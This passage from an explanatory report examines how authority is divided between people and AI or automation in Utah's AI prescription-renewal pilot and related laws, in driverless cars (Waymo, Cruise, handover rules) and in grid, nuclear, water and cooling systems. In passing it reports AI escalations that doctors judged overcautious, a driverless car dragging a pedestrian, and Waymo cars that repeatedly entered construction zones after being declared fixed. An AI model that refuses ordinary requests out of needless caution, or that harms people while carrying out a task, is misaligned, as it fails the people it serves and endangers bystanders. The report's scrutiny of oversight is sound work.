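The Utah Medical Licensing Board, most of whose members are doctors, learned of the contract only after the service had opened. In a letter of 20 April, the board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. It argued that every renewal needs a fresh clinical judgement, and that patients who keep renewing without one may stay on the wrong treatment for months or years. The American consumer group Public Citizen makes a similar objection in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026).

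The state refused the next day. Officials replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that a doctor was still reviewing every renewal and that phase two would begin only after phase one had proved consistently safe. The board could not overrule them because its role is advisory. The two sides have since formed a joint working group that helps vet new proposals. Companies may suggest their own safety benchmarks, but the state must approve them, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

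### The first five months

In May 2026 Utah published results from the first five months of its AI prescribing pilot. The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28% to a doctor. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information before deciding on the rest. They agreed with 69% of the escalations and considered the others overcautious.

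A second doctor reviewed the renewals that the first had questioned. In 97% of the recommended renewals, at least one of the two found the decision appropriate, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. At these rates, 1,000 requests would produce 720 recommended renewals, of which the first doctor would question about 65 and both doctors about 22.

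These figures are encouraging but limited. The reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, and they judged each case on the information the software had collected. If the software failed to ask about a new symptom, the reviewer might never learn of it. Reviewers also saw the software's recommendation, which can make them more likely to agree with it (automation bias). The 97% figure is also lenient, because it counts a renewal as appropriate even when one of two doctors was not satisfied. State officials had started an independent evaluation and told the board that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with each other, according to the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*.

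About three months into the pilot, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident to the state. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* adds that the disagreements between doctors and software carried at most a "minor-to-moderate" risk, and that the state did not yet have robust evidence of benefits. Outside testers who deliberately attacked the system found possible weaknesses. The state also removed one drug from the list.

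A trial of this size can miss rare dangers. If doctors review one renewal for each of 250 patients and find no dangerous ones, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2% (the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval). If they find none among all 1,250 patients in phases one and two, the rate could still be as high as about 1 in 400. Phase three would rely on samples. A 5–10% sample would include three to seven of the 65 renewals in the example that a doctor would have questioned, and those patients might already be taking the drugs.

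Utah has been slower to remove the doctors than the contract might suggest. Tanner reports that on 4 November 2026, ten months after the service opened, a licensed practitioner was still authorising every request. But the state is also extending the programme. In October it approved three more pilots that could eventually supply care plans and medication without human review, according to Vaidya (2026), in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*.

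### Utah's draft law on meaningful review

On 24 November 2026 the state published a draft law on clinical AI for its 2027 legislative session. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes three classes of system:

- An assistive system drafts notes or suggests a diagnosis, but takes no clinical action until a licensed provider decides on it.
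- A directive system acts on a patient's care first, within an approved protocol, and a provider reviews the action later.
- An integrated autonomous system makes diagnoses or treatment decisions, including prescriptions, with no meaningful review.

Directive and autonomous systems could operate only under a temporary agreement with the state like Doctronic's, and no agreement could waive liability for malpractice.

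The definition of meaningful review is the most useful part of the draft. A licensed provider has to evaluate the particular output for the particular person before it reaches them, and must have the authority to change or reject it. Five practices do not count:

- reviewing only some of the outputs;
- reviewing an output once the patient has already received it;
- verifying just that the software worked or that the paperwork is in order;
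- treating a clinician's silence as approval;
- giving a clinician too many outputs, or too little time or information, to judge each one.

By this definition, only phase one of the Doctronic pilot can include meaningful review, because doctors check too late in phase two and check only a sample in phase three. The draft prevents a company from describing either arrangement as equivalent to a doctor's approval, but does not forbid the arrangements themselves.

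The rule about overloaded clinicians deals with a problem that many oversight laws ignore, but following it could take a lot of doctors' time. If a doctor needs two minutes to judge a renewal, 1,000 renewals take more than 33 hours. A hospital that bought the software to save doctors' time would lose much of the benefit and would be tempted to rush its doctors.

Utah would also treat anyone who controls a system that acts before a clinician's review, including its developer, as a health care provider whom patients could sue for malpractice. Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, told Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts have not yet decided whether the company behind an AI prescriber is responsible as a doctor would be. Doctronic says it has malpractice insurance for its AI.

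The draft would make it legally safer for clinicians to accept an AI's answer. If a clinician acted on an output that turned out to be wrong, a court would presume that the clinician had met the standard of care, as long as nothing in the system could reasonably have revealed the error. A patient could defeat the presumption by showing that a reasonable provider would have noticed the error. Neither using AI nor declining to use it would in itself be negligent. But Nonalgorithmic describes no similar presumption for a clinician who rejects an output that turns out to be right, so the law might encourage doctors to agree with the software when they are unsure.

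Juries may already push doctors to defer to AI. Nonalgorithmic cites an experiment in which 652 American adults read about a radiologist who had missed bleeding in a patient's brain. When the story involved no AI, 56.3% sided with the patient, compared with 72.9% when an AI had flagged the bleeding and the radiologist had disagreed. The figure fell to 48.8% when participants learned that half of the AI's flags were false alarms. A hospital that wants its doctors to feel free to overrule an AI therefore has a reason to record how often the AI is wrong.

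### California's decisions on disagreement with AI

California's legislature tried to protect that freedom directly, but Governor Gavin Newsom accepted only part of what it passed. Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026) compares the bills and his reasons.

California's AB 1979, which Governor Newsom signed, requires health facilities to take reasonable steps to preserve clinicians' independent judgement when software informs care. It also bars AI from independently performing work that the law reserves for licensed people. The later phases of Utah's pilot would appear to be illegal wherever prescribing is reserved in this way.

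On 30 September 2026, Governor Newsom vetoed AB 2575, which would have protected clinicians from retaliation for overriding decision-support software. He objected that the bill would have required the state's Labor Commissioner to settle questions about clinical standards, which are outside that office's expertise. This is a fair objection to giving the commissioner that role, though the legislature could choose another body. The bill would also have made it harder to defend a lawsuit by arguing that the clinician should have overridden the AI. Without such a limit, a clinician can more easily become a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for a faulty product. Newsom's veto message does not discuss that provision.

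Newsom also vetoed SB 903, a bill on AI in mental health care. It would have let software score a questionnaire but required a licensed professional to interpret the result. He thought its restrictions were too broad, partly because they required a professional to directly approve even routine screening decisions. He invited legislators to try again.

California law therefore protects clinicians' judgement in general terms, but it lacks the specific protection from punishment that AB 2575 offered. Existing employment and malpractice law still applies. That may be enough for a doctor with a secure job, but a nurse who disagrees with a system the hospital has bought is in a weaker position.

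### Nurses who cannot overrule a system

In 2023, Melissa Beebe, a cancer nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in California, told the *Wall Street Journal* about an AI alert indicating that her patient had sepsis. She was certain it was wrong because the patient had leukaemia, which can produce similar blood counts. The hospital's rules required nurses to follow a procedure after an alert. She could override the alert with a doctor's approval, but said she could face discipline if she was wrong. She drew the patient's blood, although this carried a risk of infection, and the alert was false.

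Beebe's case shows how software classed as advisory can direct someone's work, though Beebe was a union representative and one case cannot show how often this happens. The alert was A1 for a doctor, who could disregard it, but it was close to an order for Beebe because hospital policy required a response to it. Authority over the software lay with the managers who wrote that policy, and they were not at the bedside.

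Wells and Park (2026) held focus groups with nurses and found that hospitals often expect them to work with untested tools without any guidance about who is responsible for errors. They wrote their report, *AI Comes for Nursing*, for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry. The report opens with a fictional nurse, based on real nurses' experiences, who spends a week looking for someone who can override the software that assigns her shifts. Authority over staffing software matters to patients as well, because a ward with too few nurses is dangerous.

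Utah's draft would make hospitals put some of this in writing. For every AI tool, a hospital would have to record which version it runs, which patients it is for, who may act on the output, and when a clinician must review or overrule it. The hospital would also have to name who must be told about failures and who is legally responsible, and it could not make using the tool a condition of employment. These records would have told Beebe whether she needed a doctor's approval, but a nurse also needs a doctor who can respond quickly and some assurance that an honest mistake will not end her career.

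### Giving doctors and AI separate tasks

All these rules try to make a clinician's review of AI more effective. Pranav Rajpurkar, a computer scientist at Harvard, and Eric Topol, a cardiologist at Scripps Research, argued in the journal *Radiology* in 2025 that hospitals should often separate the work instead. Rajpurkar had helped run the experiment in which 227 radiologists gained no accuracy on average from an AI's predictions. He and Topol proposed three arrangements:

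- The AI works first, for example by assembling the patient's history, and the radiologist then interprets the images.
- The radiologist interprets the images first, and the AI then drafts the report.
- The AI handles some cases alone, and radiologists handle the rest.

Separation means radiologists don't have to merge two opinions, which the experiment suggested they do badly. Checking is still necessary, because a history that omits an earlier cancer can mislead the radiologist who relies on it, and a drafted report can reverse a finding such as "no sign of a fracture". Dividing the cases puts some patients at A3, so it needs the kind of evidence that the FDA required for eye screening. Someone also has to decide which cases to leave to the AI.

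The Swedish mammography trial is the best test so far of letting AI help divide the work. It randomly assigned women to AI-supported screening or the standard two readings. Gommers and colleagues reported in January 2026 that screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for standard screening, without more false alarms. Cancers found between screenings were 12% less common with AI, but that difference could be due to chance. An earlier interim analysis of about 80,000 of the 106,000 women found that radiologists did 44% fewer readings with AI (46,345 compared with 83,231).

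Radiologists kept more authority in this trial than they would under Rajpurkar and Topol's third arrangement. At least one radiologist read every scan and could call the woman back regardless of her score. A more cautious programme could also lower the score at which a scan goes to a second radiologist, though this would create more work.

The trial does not prove that sorting alone caused the improvement, because the software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists to examine. The trial combined separate tasks with the kind of assistance that Rajpurkar and Topol criticise, and the combination worked well.

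### Monitoring after deployment

When nobody approves individual cases, someone has to notice if the software gets worse. This can happen when patients, scanners or treatments change, or when the vendor changes the product. According to TechTarget, Mello warns of "scope creep", in which a vendor substantially changes a system after a hospital has accepted it and faces less scrutiny than it did at first.

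The published evidence on such monitoring is poor. *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies of clinical AI in use. Nearly all the projects had involved doctors in development and testing, but none reported a formal way for clinicians to keep overseeing the system afterwards. Yesil concludes that oversight ends once the software is in use, but this goes further than the evidence, because 12 studies is a small sample and a hospital may monitor a system without describing this in a research paper.

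A larger survey suggests that hospitals differ in whether they test predictive models. Paige Nong and colleagues reported in *Health Affairs* in 2025 that about 65% of American hospitals used such models in 2023. Of these, 61% had tested a model's accuracy on their own patients' data, and 44% had tested it for bias. The survey does not show how often they repeated the tests. Hospitals that built their own models were more likely to test them, so patients at hospitals with fewer technical staff may have less protection.

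Monitoring may become harder for American hospitals. From 28 December 2026, a federal rule will no longer require certified health record systems to disclose how their predictive tools were built and how well they perform, according to Nonalgorithmic. Utah's draft would make hospitals obtain this information before they use a tool. Large hospital groups can insist on it in a contract, but small rural hospitals have less bargaining power.

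Hospitals also need to know what result would justify withdrawing a system. Tanner reports that Brian Anderson, who leads the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group, asked at a conference whether 95% accuracy is good enough for a sepsis algorithm, or 80%, or 70%, and said that nobody knows. A single accuracy figure is not enough to decide this, because a missed case of sepsis does far more harm than a false alarm, and the tolerable number of each depends on how many patients the staff can check. A hospital could still set its own limits for missed cases and false alarms before it starts using the software, and name the person who will switch the software off if it exceeds either limit.

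## How authority is arranged in vehicles

A driver at 70 mph can't take a few minutes to think about whether to trust a piece of software, as a doctor often can. As cars do more of the driving, authority over individual manoeuvres therefore passes from the person in the seat to the car's software. Other people keep broader powers. Remote staff can advise the software, companies decide where and when their cars run, and regulators can take the cars off the road.

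### The SAE levels

SAE International, an engineers' association, sorts driving automation into six levels, based mainly on who has to watch the road and who has to respond when the system fails or cannot cope.

| Level | What the car does | Who watches the road | Who responds to a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Warns or intervenes briefly, as in automatic emergency braking | Driver | Driver |
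| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Driver | Driver |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Driver | Driver |
| 3 | Does all the driving in limited conditions | Car | Person, when the car asks |
| 4 | Does all the driving in limited conditions | Car | Car |
| 5 | Drives anywhere a person could | Car | Car |

The limited conditions, such as particular roads, speeds and weather, are called the car's operational design domain, which can be very narrow. In December 2025 China approved two Level 3 models, one for certain roads in Chongqing at up to 50 km/h and the other for certain roads in Beijing at up to 80 km/h.

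A level describes a feature in use, so the same car may run at Level 3 in a traffic jam and at Level 2 when the jam clears. The driver's job changes with the level. At Level 3 the driver may look away until the car signals them to take over. At Level 2 the driver has to supervise constantly, and the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey points out that Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" also requires this.

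Level 3 cars are still rare. According to the California State Assembly, 36 companies have permits to test automated vehicles in California with a driver on board, and six have permits to test without a driver, but only one company has a permit to deploy a Level 3 car.

At Level 4 nobody in the car needs to be able to drive, and people control the risk mainly through the operational design domain. A company can narrow that domain while engineers look for the cause of a fault. The American road safety regulator, NHTSA, records that Waymo tightened its weather limits in April 2026 as a temporary remedy for a defect.

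### Handing control back to the driver

UN Regulation 157, which applies in places including the European Union, Britain and Japan, sets rules for Level 3 cars that keep themselves in lane. They may drive themselves only on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a barrier between opposing traffic. The first version, in force from 2021, allowed speeds up to 60 km/h, and a later amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h.

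Suppose such a car is travelling at 130 km/h and runs into rain too heavy for its sensors. The handover goes as follows:

1. The car issues a transition demand, a visual signal together with a sound or vibration, asking the driver to take over. If it knows of the problem in advance, such as the end of the motorway, it must ask early enough to be able to stop first.
2. It keeps driving while it waits, and may slow down.
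3. After four seconds at most, it makes the warning more intense.
4. The driver takes over with the steering wheel or pedals. An accidental knock on the wheel does not count.
5. If the driver has not responded, the car begins a minimum risk manoeuvre, normally no sooner than ten seconds after the first signal. It switches on its hazard lights and slows to a stop, in its lane or, if it is able to change lanes safely, somewhere better such as the hard shoulder.
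6. Once the manoeuvre is over, the driver cannot switch the system on again until the car has been turned off and restarted.

A car at 130 km/h covers about 360 metres during the ten-second wait for the driver to take over. The regulation aims for braking no harder than 4 metres per second squared, and stopping at that rate takes another nine seconds and 160 metres. The car therefore travels more than half a kilometre between the request for the driver to take over and the stop. After a severe failure, the car can skip the wait and begin the stopping manoeuvre at once.

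The driver can normally override the car at any time, but the software may weaken or ignore the driver's steering or braking if it would cause an imminent collision.

The car also monitors the driver, who has to stay belted, in the seat and awake. If it detects no signs of alertness, such as blinking or deliberate movement, it warns the driver and then issues a transition demand. In September 2025, China's industry ministry proposed similar checks for Level 2 cars in a draft standard. A car would have to detect when the driver's hands were off the wheel or eyes were off the road, and temporarily withdraw assistance if the driver kept ignoring its warnings. Such rules give the car limited power over the person supervising it, although that person can still drive by hand.

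### How long drivers need

Most drivers can take over from automation within ten seconds. In 2019 Bo Zhang and colleagues combined 129 studies of these takeovers and found an average time of just under three seconds. The averages for different test conditions ranged from less than one second to almost 20. Drivers took longer when holding a phone or tablet, and responded faster when the situation was urgent.

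Drivers can take much longer to resume control when there is no emergency. Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton reported in 2017 that 26 people in a simulator took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to do so when asked. The slowest would not yet have taken over when a car under Regulation 157 began to stop.

Drivers can also take back the wheel before they are ready to drive well. In a 2013 experiment by Christian Gold and colleagues, drivers given five seconds' warning reacted faster than those given seven, but their responses were worse. Natasha Merat and colleagues found in 2014 that drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again. Nearly all of this evidence comes from simulators, where people know they cannot get hurt and usually expect something to happen. Drivers might be slower on a real motorway after an hour with nothing to do.

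In 2013, Google let employees try its self-driving cars, and some of them put on make-up, used their phones or fell asleep at up to 56 mph. The project, which later became Waymo, gave up on handing control back to the driver and aimed for cars that never need one.

### Remote assistance

Waymo's driverless cars still ask remote workers for advice, which the software may reject. According to Waymo, about 70 workers were on duty at a time in February 2026, for a fleet that drove more than four million miles and provided over 400,000 rides a week. Around the clock, that makes 11,760 hours of work a week, or one hour for about every 340 miles and 34 rides. If the cars asked for help once a mile, each worker would have less than 11 seconds per question. The true rate must be far lower, but no company has disclosed it.

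Half of Waymo's remote workers are abroad. They must hold a local driving licence but don't need an American one. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey criticises this because road rules differ between countries. A team in the United States handles the harder jobs, such as dealing with the emergency services after a collision.

Tesla gives its remote staff more power, letting them take control of a car and drive it at up to 10 mph. Some research suggests that a delay of 300 milliseconds is enough to make remote driving dangerous, and a car at 10 mph covers about 1.3 metres in that time. Tesla did not give the senator's office any figures for its delays. May Mobility's one-way delay averaged 100 to 140 milliseconds, and the company put its worst case at 500 milliseconds.

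Several companies design their cars to pull over or stop if they cannot reach a remote worker in time. Senator Markey's office objects that this design assumes the car can reach safety without advice. A crash in San Francisco in October 2023 shows why that assumption matters. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over with her underneath. Staying where it had stopped would have been much safer. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that month.

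### Who decides in California

The California DMV decides whether and where driverless cars may use the state's roads. The California Public Utilities Commission then decides whether a company may carry passengers, based on a plan for keeping them safe (*Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A*, 2026). Passengers have no formal power over the fleet, but they must be able to contact the company during a ride and get a timely response.

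Cities have little say either. When Waymo applied to expand its passenger service, the San Diego Metropolitan Transit System protested that stalled cars could block its buses and trolleys, and asked for local control. The commission's staff rejected the protest because it challenged settled policy rather than Waymo's safety plan. They approved the expansion on 14 August 2026, almost nine months after the DMV approved the new areas.

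California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes rules adopted in April that give local emergency officials the authority to declare an area off limits to autonomous vehicles. Companies then have two minutes to direct their cars out of it. They must also give emergency crews access to a manual override and answer their calls within 30 seconds. Answering that quickly would have helped during the San Francisco power cut. Some of the rules take effect later than others.

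The April rules also let the DMV restrict a company's fleet size, locations, speeds or weather conditions without suspending its whole permit. The DMV imposed such a restriction on Waymo seven months later.

### The freeway order

Waymo's cars began driving into closed freeway lanes in the spring. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes six cases in Phoenix, on 11 and 19 April, when the cars drove past ramp closure signs and into planned construction zones. A Waymo safety committee restricted freeway driving until the company had improved the cars' information about closures and their response to them.

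On 18 May seven more cars entered lanes with active construction in the San Francisco Bay Area by driving between the cones. The software had failed to recognise the construction zone, given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. Waymo's committee restricted freeway driving again the next day. In June the company decided to recall 3,871 vehicles, which meant changing their software. The new version was supposed to recognise construction zones better and slow the car if it might be in one. Waymo also gave remote staff more ability to help a car that had entered a zone.

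Waymo finished the update on 29 June. It told NHTSA that it began resuming freeway operations on 25 June, but *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) dates the return to late July. The recall report does not say whether the June driving included paying passengers.

The repair did not solve the problem. On 5 November three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day another Waymo tried to pass California Highway Patrol cars on Interstate 280 in San Francisco, according to the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). The patrol was running a traffic break, in which police cars hold back the vehicles behind them. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that an officer swerved in front of the Waymo to make it slow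 down.

On 11 November the DMV changed Waymo's permits for deployment and driverless testing to bar its driverless cars from every freeway in the state. It found that the cars posed an "imminent hazard" because they kept entering construction zones where people were working, despite the earlier restrictions and repairs. The order became public on 17 November. Waymo responded that the encounters on Route 101 had caused no injuries or collisions.

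The order applies only in California, but Waymo also paused driverless freeway trips in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, its other freeway markets. It continues to carry passengers on ordinary streets and to test on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel.

Before the cars can return to California's freeways, Waymo must give the DMV evidence that they can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations within their operational design domain. The DMV will review the evidence and keep the restriction if it still finds a hazard. Potter notes that the DMV has given no timetable.

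These conditions are clearer than those in most laws on AI because they specify who may authorise a restart and what the company has to prove. They do not specify how much evidence is enough, and as in Utah's prescription pilot, a system can pass a test and still have rare failures. If Waymo's cars passed 1,000 construction zones without entering one, the true rate of incursions could still be as high as 1 in 330. At that rate, a large fleet would enter construction zones frequently.

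These events are also evidence about who should approve a restart. In April and May Waymo promptly stopped its own cars, using information that only it had at first. But it also decided for itself when they were ready to return, and more incursions followed. An outside regulator might have made the same mistake, since the repair may have looked convincing in June, but it would not have lost income by waiting.

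### Crash records without a driver

The same company's crash record supports removing the driver. In 2025 Kristofer Kusano and colleagues published a comparison in the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention* that covered 56.7 million miles in Waymo cars with nobody at the wheel. They compared the crashes with what human drivers would be expected to have over the same distance in the same cities:

| Type of crash | Reduction compared with human drivers |
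|---|---|
| Suspected serious injury or death | 85% |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 92% |
| Injury to a cyclist | 82% |
| Injury to a motorcyclist | 82% |
| Injury in a collision between vehicles at a junction | 96% |

The researchers worked for Waymo, but insurance data are consistent with their findings. Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re studied 25.3 million miles of Waymo driving and found two claims for bodily injury, where human drivers would have had about 26. Potter quotes more recent company figures that put the reduction in serious crashes at 95%.

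These differences are large, and errors in the human benchmark are unlikely to explain all of them. But the 2025 comparison covers only ordinary streets, so it cannot show that the cars are safe on freeways. Crash statistics also leave out near misses, such as when a car drives fast past road workers and hits nobody, but could have killed someone on a slightly different path.

Deaths are too rare to show quickly whether self-driving cars are deadlier than human drivers. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, calculated in 2016 that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it was no deadlier than American drivers. A fleet driving four million miles a week would need well over a year to cover that distance, and a major software change partway through would make the earlier miles less informative.

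The comparison is with ordinary drivers, not with driverless cars that have an attentive person on board. Such a person might prevent some of the remaining crashes, but the Uber crash in Tempe and the handover experiments suggest that people in that job often fail to pay attention or respond too late. The evidence therefore favours removing the driver on city streets and controlling the risk through the fleet's limits and permits, but the November incidents are a good reason to wait before doing so on freeways.

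### Cars without steering wheels

Regulators wrote American vehicle safety standards for cars with drivers, and companies need an exemption to leave out required controls. In July 2026 the United States approved some robotaxis without steering wheels. Nobody on board such a car can take over, so a passenger in trouble has to rely on a stop button or a call to the company. Firefighters who find one blocking a street also need another way to move it.

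States vary in how much proof they require. California makes a company test ordinary-sized vehicles for 50,000 miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one, then submit a structured argument that the vehicles are safe. Texas had no such permit system until 2026, when it began requiring companies to obtain state authorisation for commercial driverless vehicles. Companies there certify that their vehicles can obey traffic law and reach a safe condition if the system fails. The Texas approach lets companies start a service sooner, but leaves more of the checking until after something has gone wrong.

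Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 changes who is legally responsible for the driving. Before a car can qualify as self-driving, a company must take responsibility for how it drives. The government must set safety principles that aim for at least the standard of a careful and competent human driver. If the car has a "user-in-charge", a person who may have to take over, that person generally cannot be prosecuted for how the car drives itself. A fleet without users-in-charge needs a licensed operator. A 2018 law makes the insurer compensate victims first and lets it recover the money from whoever is liable, such as the manufacturer. The government plans to bring the full system into force in 2027.

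The user still has duties, including keeping the car insured and staying fit to drive. Protection from prosecution ends when the time allowed for a transition demand runs out, even if the user has not taken the wheel. The Act requires that time to be long enough for the user to prepare and take over. If regulators allowed ten seconds, some of the people in Eriksson and Stanton's experiment would have become legally responsible for a car they were not yet driving.

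## How authority is arranged in power grids, plants and other infrastructure

Some faults on a power grid need a response faster than any person could manage, while others develop over an hour or more. Grid engineers have therefore long let machines handle whatever is too fast for people, while people handle the rest and set the machines' limits. AI is now entering this arrangement, mostly for the slower tasks.

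### Who controls the grid

Power stations have to produce almost exactly as much electricity as customers use at every moment. The North American grid runs at 60 cycles a second (60 hertz), and this frequency falls when customers use more than the power stations supply. If it falls too far, power stations disconnect to protect themselves, which makes the shortage worse. Several layers of control prevent this:

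| Who or what acts | Typical speed | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Protective relays | About a tenth of a second | Disconnect a short-circuited line |
| Generator controls and emergency relays | Up to several seconds | Raise output, or cut off some customers if the frequency drops too low |
| Automatic generation control | Every few seconds | Adjusts power stations to match demand |
| Certified operators | Minutes | Switch lines, call up power stations, order cuts |
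| Reliability coordinator | Minutes to hours | Watches a wide area and instructs the operators |

The machines in the first three rows act without human approval. The people in the last two rows work under mandatory standards from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC). A transmission operator, which runs the high-voltage lines in an area, must keep that area reliable "via its own actions or by issuing operating instructions", in the words of Alberta's version of the rule, AESO's *TOP 001 AB 6*. A balancing authority, which matches supply to demand, has a similar duty. Either can order local electricity companies to cut off customers (known as shedding load).

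Both must obey the reliability coordinator. A recipient may refuse an instruction only if carrying it out is physically impossible or would breach safety, equipment or legal requirements. The staff who give these instructions in real time need a NERC certificate for their role, earned by examination and kept through continuing training. Because the standards place these duties on companies and their certified staff, an operator who follows a program's bad advice is still responsible for the decision.

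Texas came close to losing its whole grid on 15 February 2021, when a winter storm shut down many power stations. The state's grid operator, ERCOT, ordered transmission companies to cut off customers. The grid's frequency stayed below 59.4 hertz for more than four minutes, and if it had stayed there for nine, many more power stations could have disconnected automatically. It fell to just above 59.3 hertz, the point at which relays would have begun cutting off customers without an order. People made the decision because they had a few minutes to act, and the relays were a backup in case they were too slow.

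### The 2003 blackout

On 14 August 2003 about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power. The blackout began in Ohio, in the area served by the utility FirstEnergy. At 2.14 p.m. the alarm software in its control room stopped working. The operators' screens did not show this, and they took the lack of alarms to mean that the grid was in order.

Between 3.05 and 3.42 p.m. three high-voltage lines sagged into trees and disconnected. Neighbouring companies and others telephoned about problems, but the operators' screens did not show them. FirstEnergy's computer staff knew that servers had failed, and they restarted one without checking with the operators that the alarms worked again. The reliability coordinator could not see the danger either. Its software for estimating the state of the grid was down for most of the afternoon, partly because an analyst had repaired it and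 then forgotten to turn its automatic updates back on.

A fourth line overloaded and disconnected at about 4.06 p.m., and the failure spread too fast for anyone to stop. Within eight minutes more than 500 generating units had shut down. A joint American and Canadian task force estimated that cutting 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before the fourth line failed might have prevented the blackout. The operators had an hour to do this after the first line failed, but they did not know they needed to.

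The operators at Three Mile Island had too many alarms and misread them, while FirstEnergy's operators had none. Their halting authority was useless without working monitoring, and they had no way to tell that it had failed. NERC's standards now require a separate monitor that alerts operators when the alarm system stops. ERCOT's *Operating Procedure Manual* (2026) includes both a serious loss of monitoring or control for 30 minutes and the sudden loss of 1,400 megawatts of generation in the same list of grid events.

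A monitor of this kind detects a program that has stopped, but it might not detect an AI alarm filter that keeps running and ranks an important alarm as trivial. A control room with such a filter could send it test alarms at random times and check that they reach the operators, much as airport security software adds images of weapons to X-ray scans.

### Forecasts, outages and advice

Grid operators use AI most readily where people have time to correct it. The California Independent System Operator (CAISO), which runs most of the state's grid, has begun using machine learning to forecast solar and wind output, line congestion, and the demand left for other power stations to meet, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 833* (2025). A bad forecast can leave too few power stations ready for the evening, but operators can compare the forecast with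 actual demand through the day.

CAISO also uses AI to manage planned outages. Companies ask to disconnect lines or power stations for repairs, and CAISO has to check that the rest of the grid can run safely without them. OATI, which sells software to the electricity industry, reports that processing windows have fallen from six hours to 15 minutes or less. This figure comes from a company promoting its conference, and it measures only speed. To find out whether the decisions are good, CAISO would need to count the dangerous combinations of outages that the software missed and those that CAISO's staff caught.

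ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) proposes systems that give operators recommendations during "critical moments" so that they can decide faster. Operators have the least time to check a doubtful recommendation during an emergency, so automation bias could do the most harm then.

American national laboratories are studying how operators would work with such tools. *Generative AI for Grid Operations* (2025), a presentation by the National Laboratory of the Rockies, lists habits that organisations need to run hazardous systems safely, including a reluctance to simplify complicated situations and deference to experts. A language model that summarises 200 alarms in one paragraph could weaken the reluctance to simplify, even if the summary is accurate.

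The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) has a way to measure part of this effect. It describes training staff from four utilities in a simulated control room, where the trainer periodically asked operators questions to test how well they understood the situation. PNNL is also developing training in AI literacy. Trainers could ask operators the same questions with and without an AI adviser, to see whether the adviser made them less aware of the grid even when their decisions were right.

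### Nuclear and water plants

Nuclear companies have started by using AI for paperwork. Diablo Canyon, a nuclear power station in California, uses generative AI to search its files and gather information for regulatory filings. The California Senate Committee on Energy, Utilities and Communications' *SB 1011* (2026) calls this the first commercial use of generative AI at an American nuclear plant. In July 2025 Idaho National Laboratory announced that it would use Microsoft's AI to help draft safety reports for licence applications. Engineers have time to check such a report before anyone relies on it, but an error they miss could affect a reactor's operation for years.

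The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) expects to examine AI systems more closely the more they decide without people. Its AI plan for 2023 to 2027 sets out four levels, from software that gives people information to software that makes decisions with no human intervention. In 2024 the NRC published joint principles with the British and Canadian regulators that also cover how serious a failure would be. A document search and a reactor controller could therefore need very different evidence even if they ran on the same model. The NRC's rules for newer reactors already reserve emergency departures from a licence for a licensed person.

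People usually have more time to correct an error in water treatment than in a power grid. In February 2021 someone at a plant in Oldsmar, Florida, raised the setting for lye, a caustic chemical, to about 100 times its normal level. An operator noticed and changed it back immediately. The water would have taken more than a day to reach customers and would have gone through other checks on the way. Officials blamed an intruder, but a former city manager later said that an employee had probably made a mistake. An AI that adjusted the dose could make the same change because of a faulty sensor. A fixed upper limit on the dose would prevent the change whether an intruder, an employee or an AI tried to make it.

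California's water regulator recommends machine learning for analysing data and making predictions, tasks that involve much less authority than dosing chemicals. Security is another reason for caution. WaterISAC's *CISA and Partners Publish Guidance on the Principles for the Secure Integration* (2025) warned water companies that attackers increasingly target industrial control systems. An attacker who took over an AI that controls the pumps would control them too.

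### Google's data-centre cooling

Google's cooling system is an early and unusually well-documented example of direct AI control. A data centre needs constant cooling, and its pumps, chillers and cooling towers affect each other in ways that are hard to express in fixed rules. Gamble and Gao's 2018 account describes how the system chose its actions:

1. Neural networks used the latest sensor readings to predict how different combinations of actions would affect energy use.
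2. The system discarded actions if it was not confident enough in its predictions.
3. It chose the action expected to save the most energy within safety limits that the operators had defined.
4. The data centre's own control system checked the instruction against a separate set of limits before carrying it out.

Google's operators could switch the cooling from AI control back to conventional rules at any time, and it switched back automatically if the AI system failed. Google also kept the AI within a narrower range than the equipment allowed, accepting smaller energy savings for the sake of safety. The system saved about 30% of cooling energy on average after several months, up from 12% when it started.

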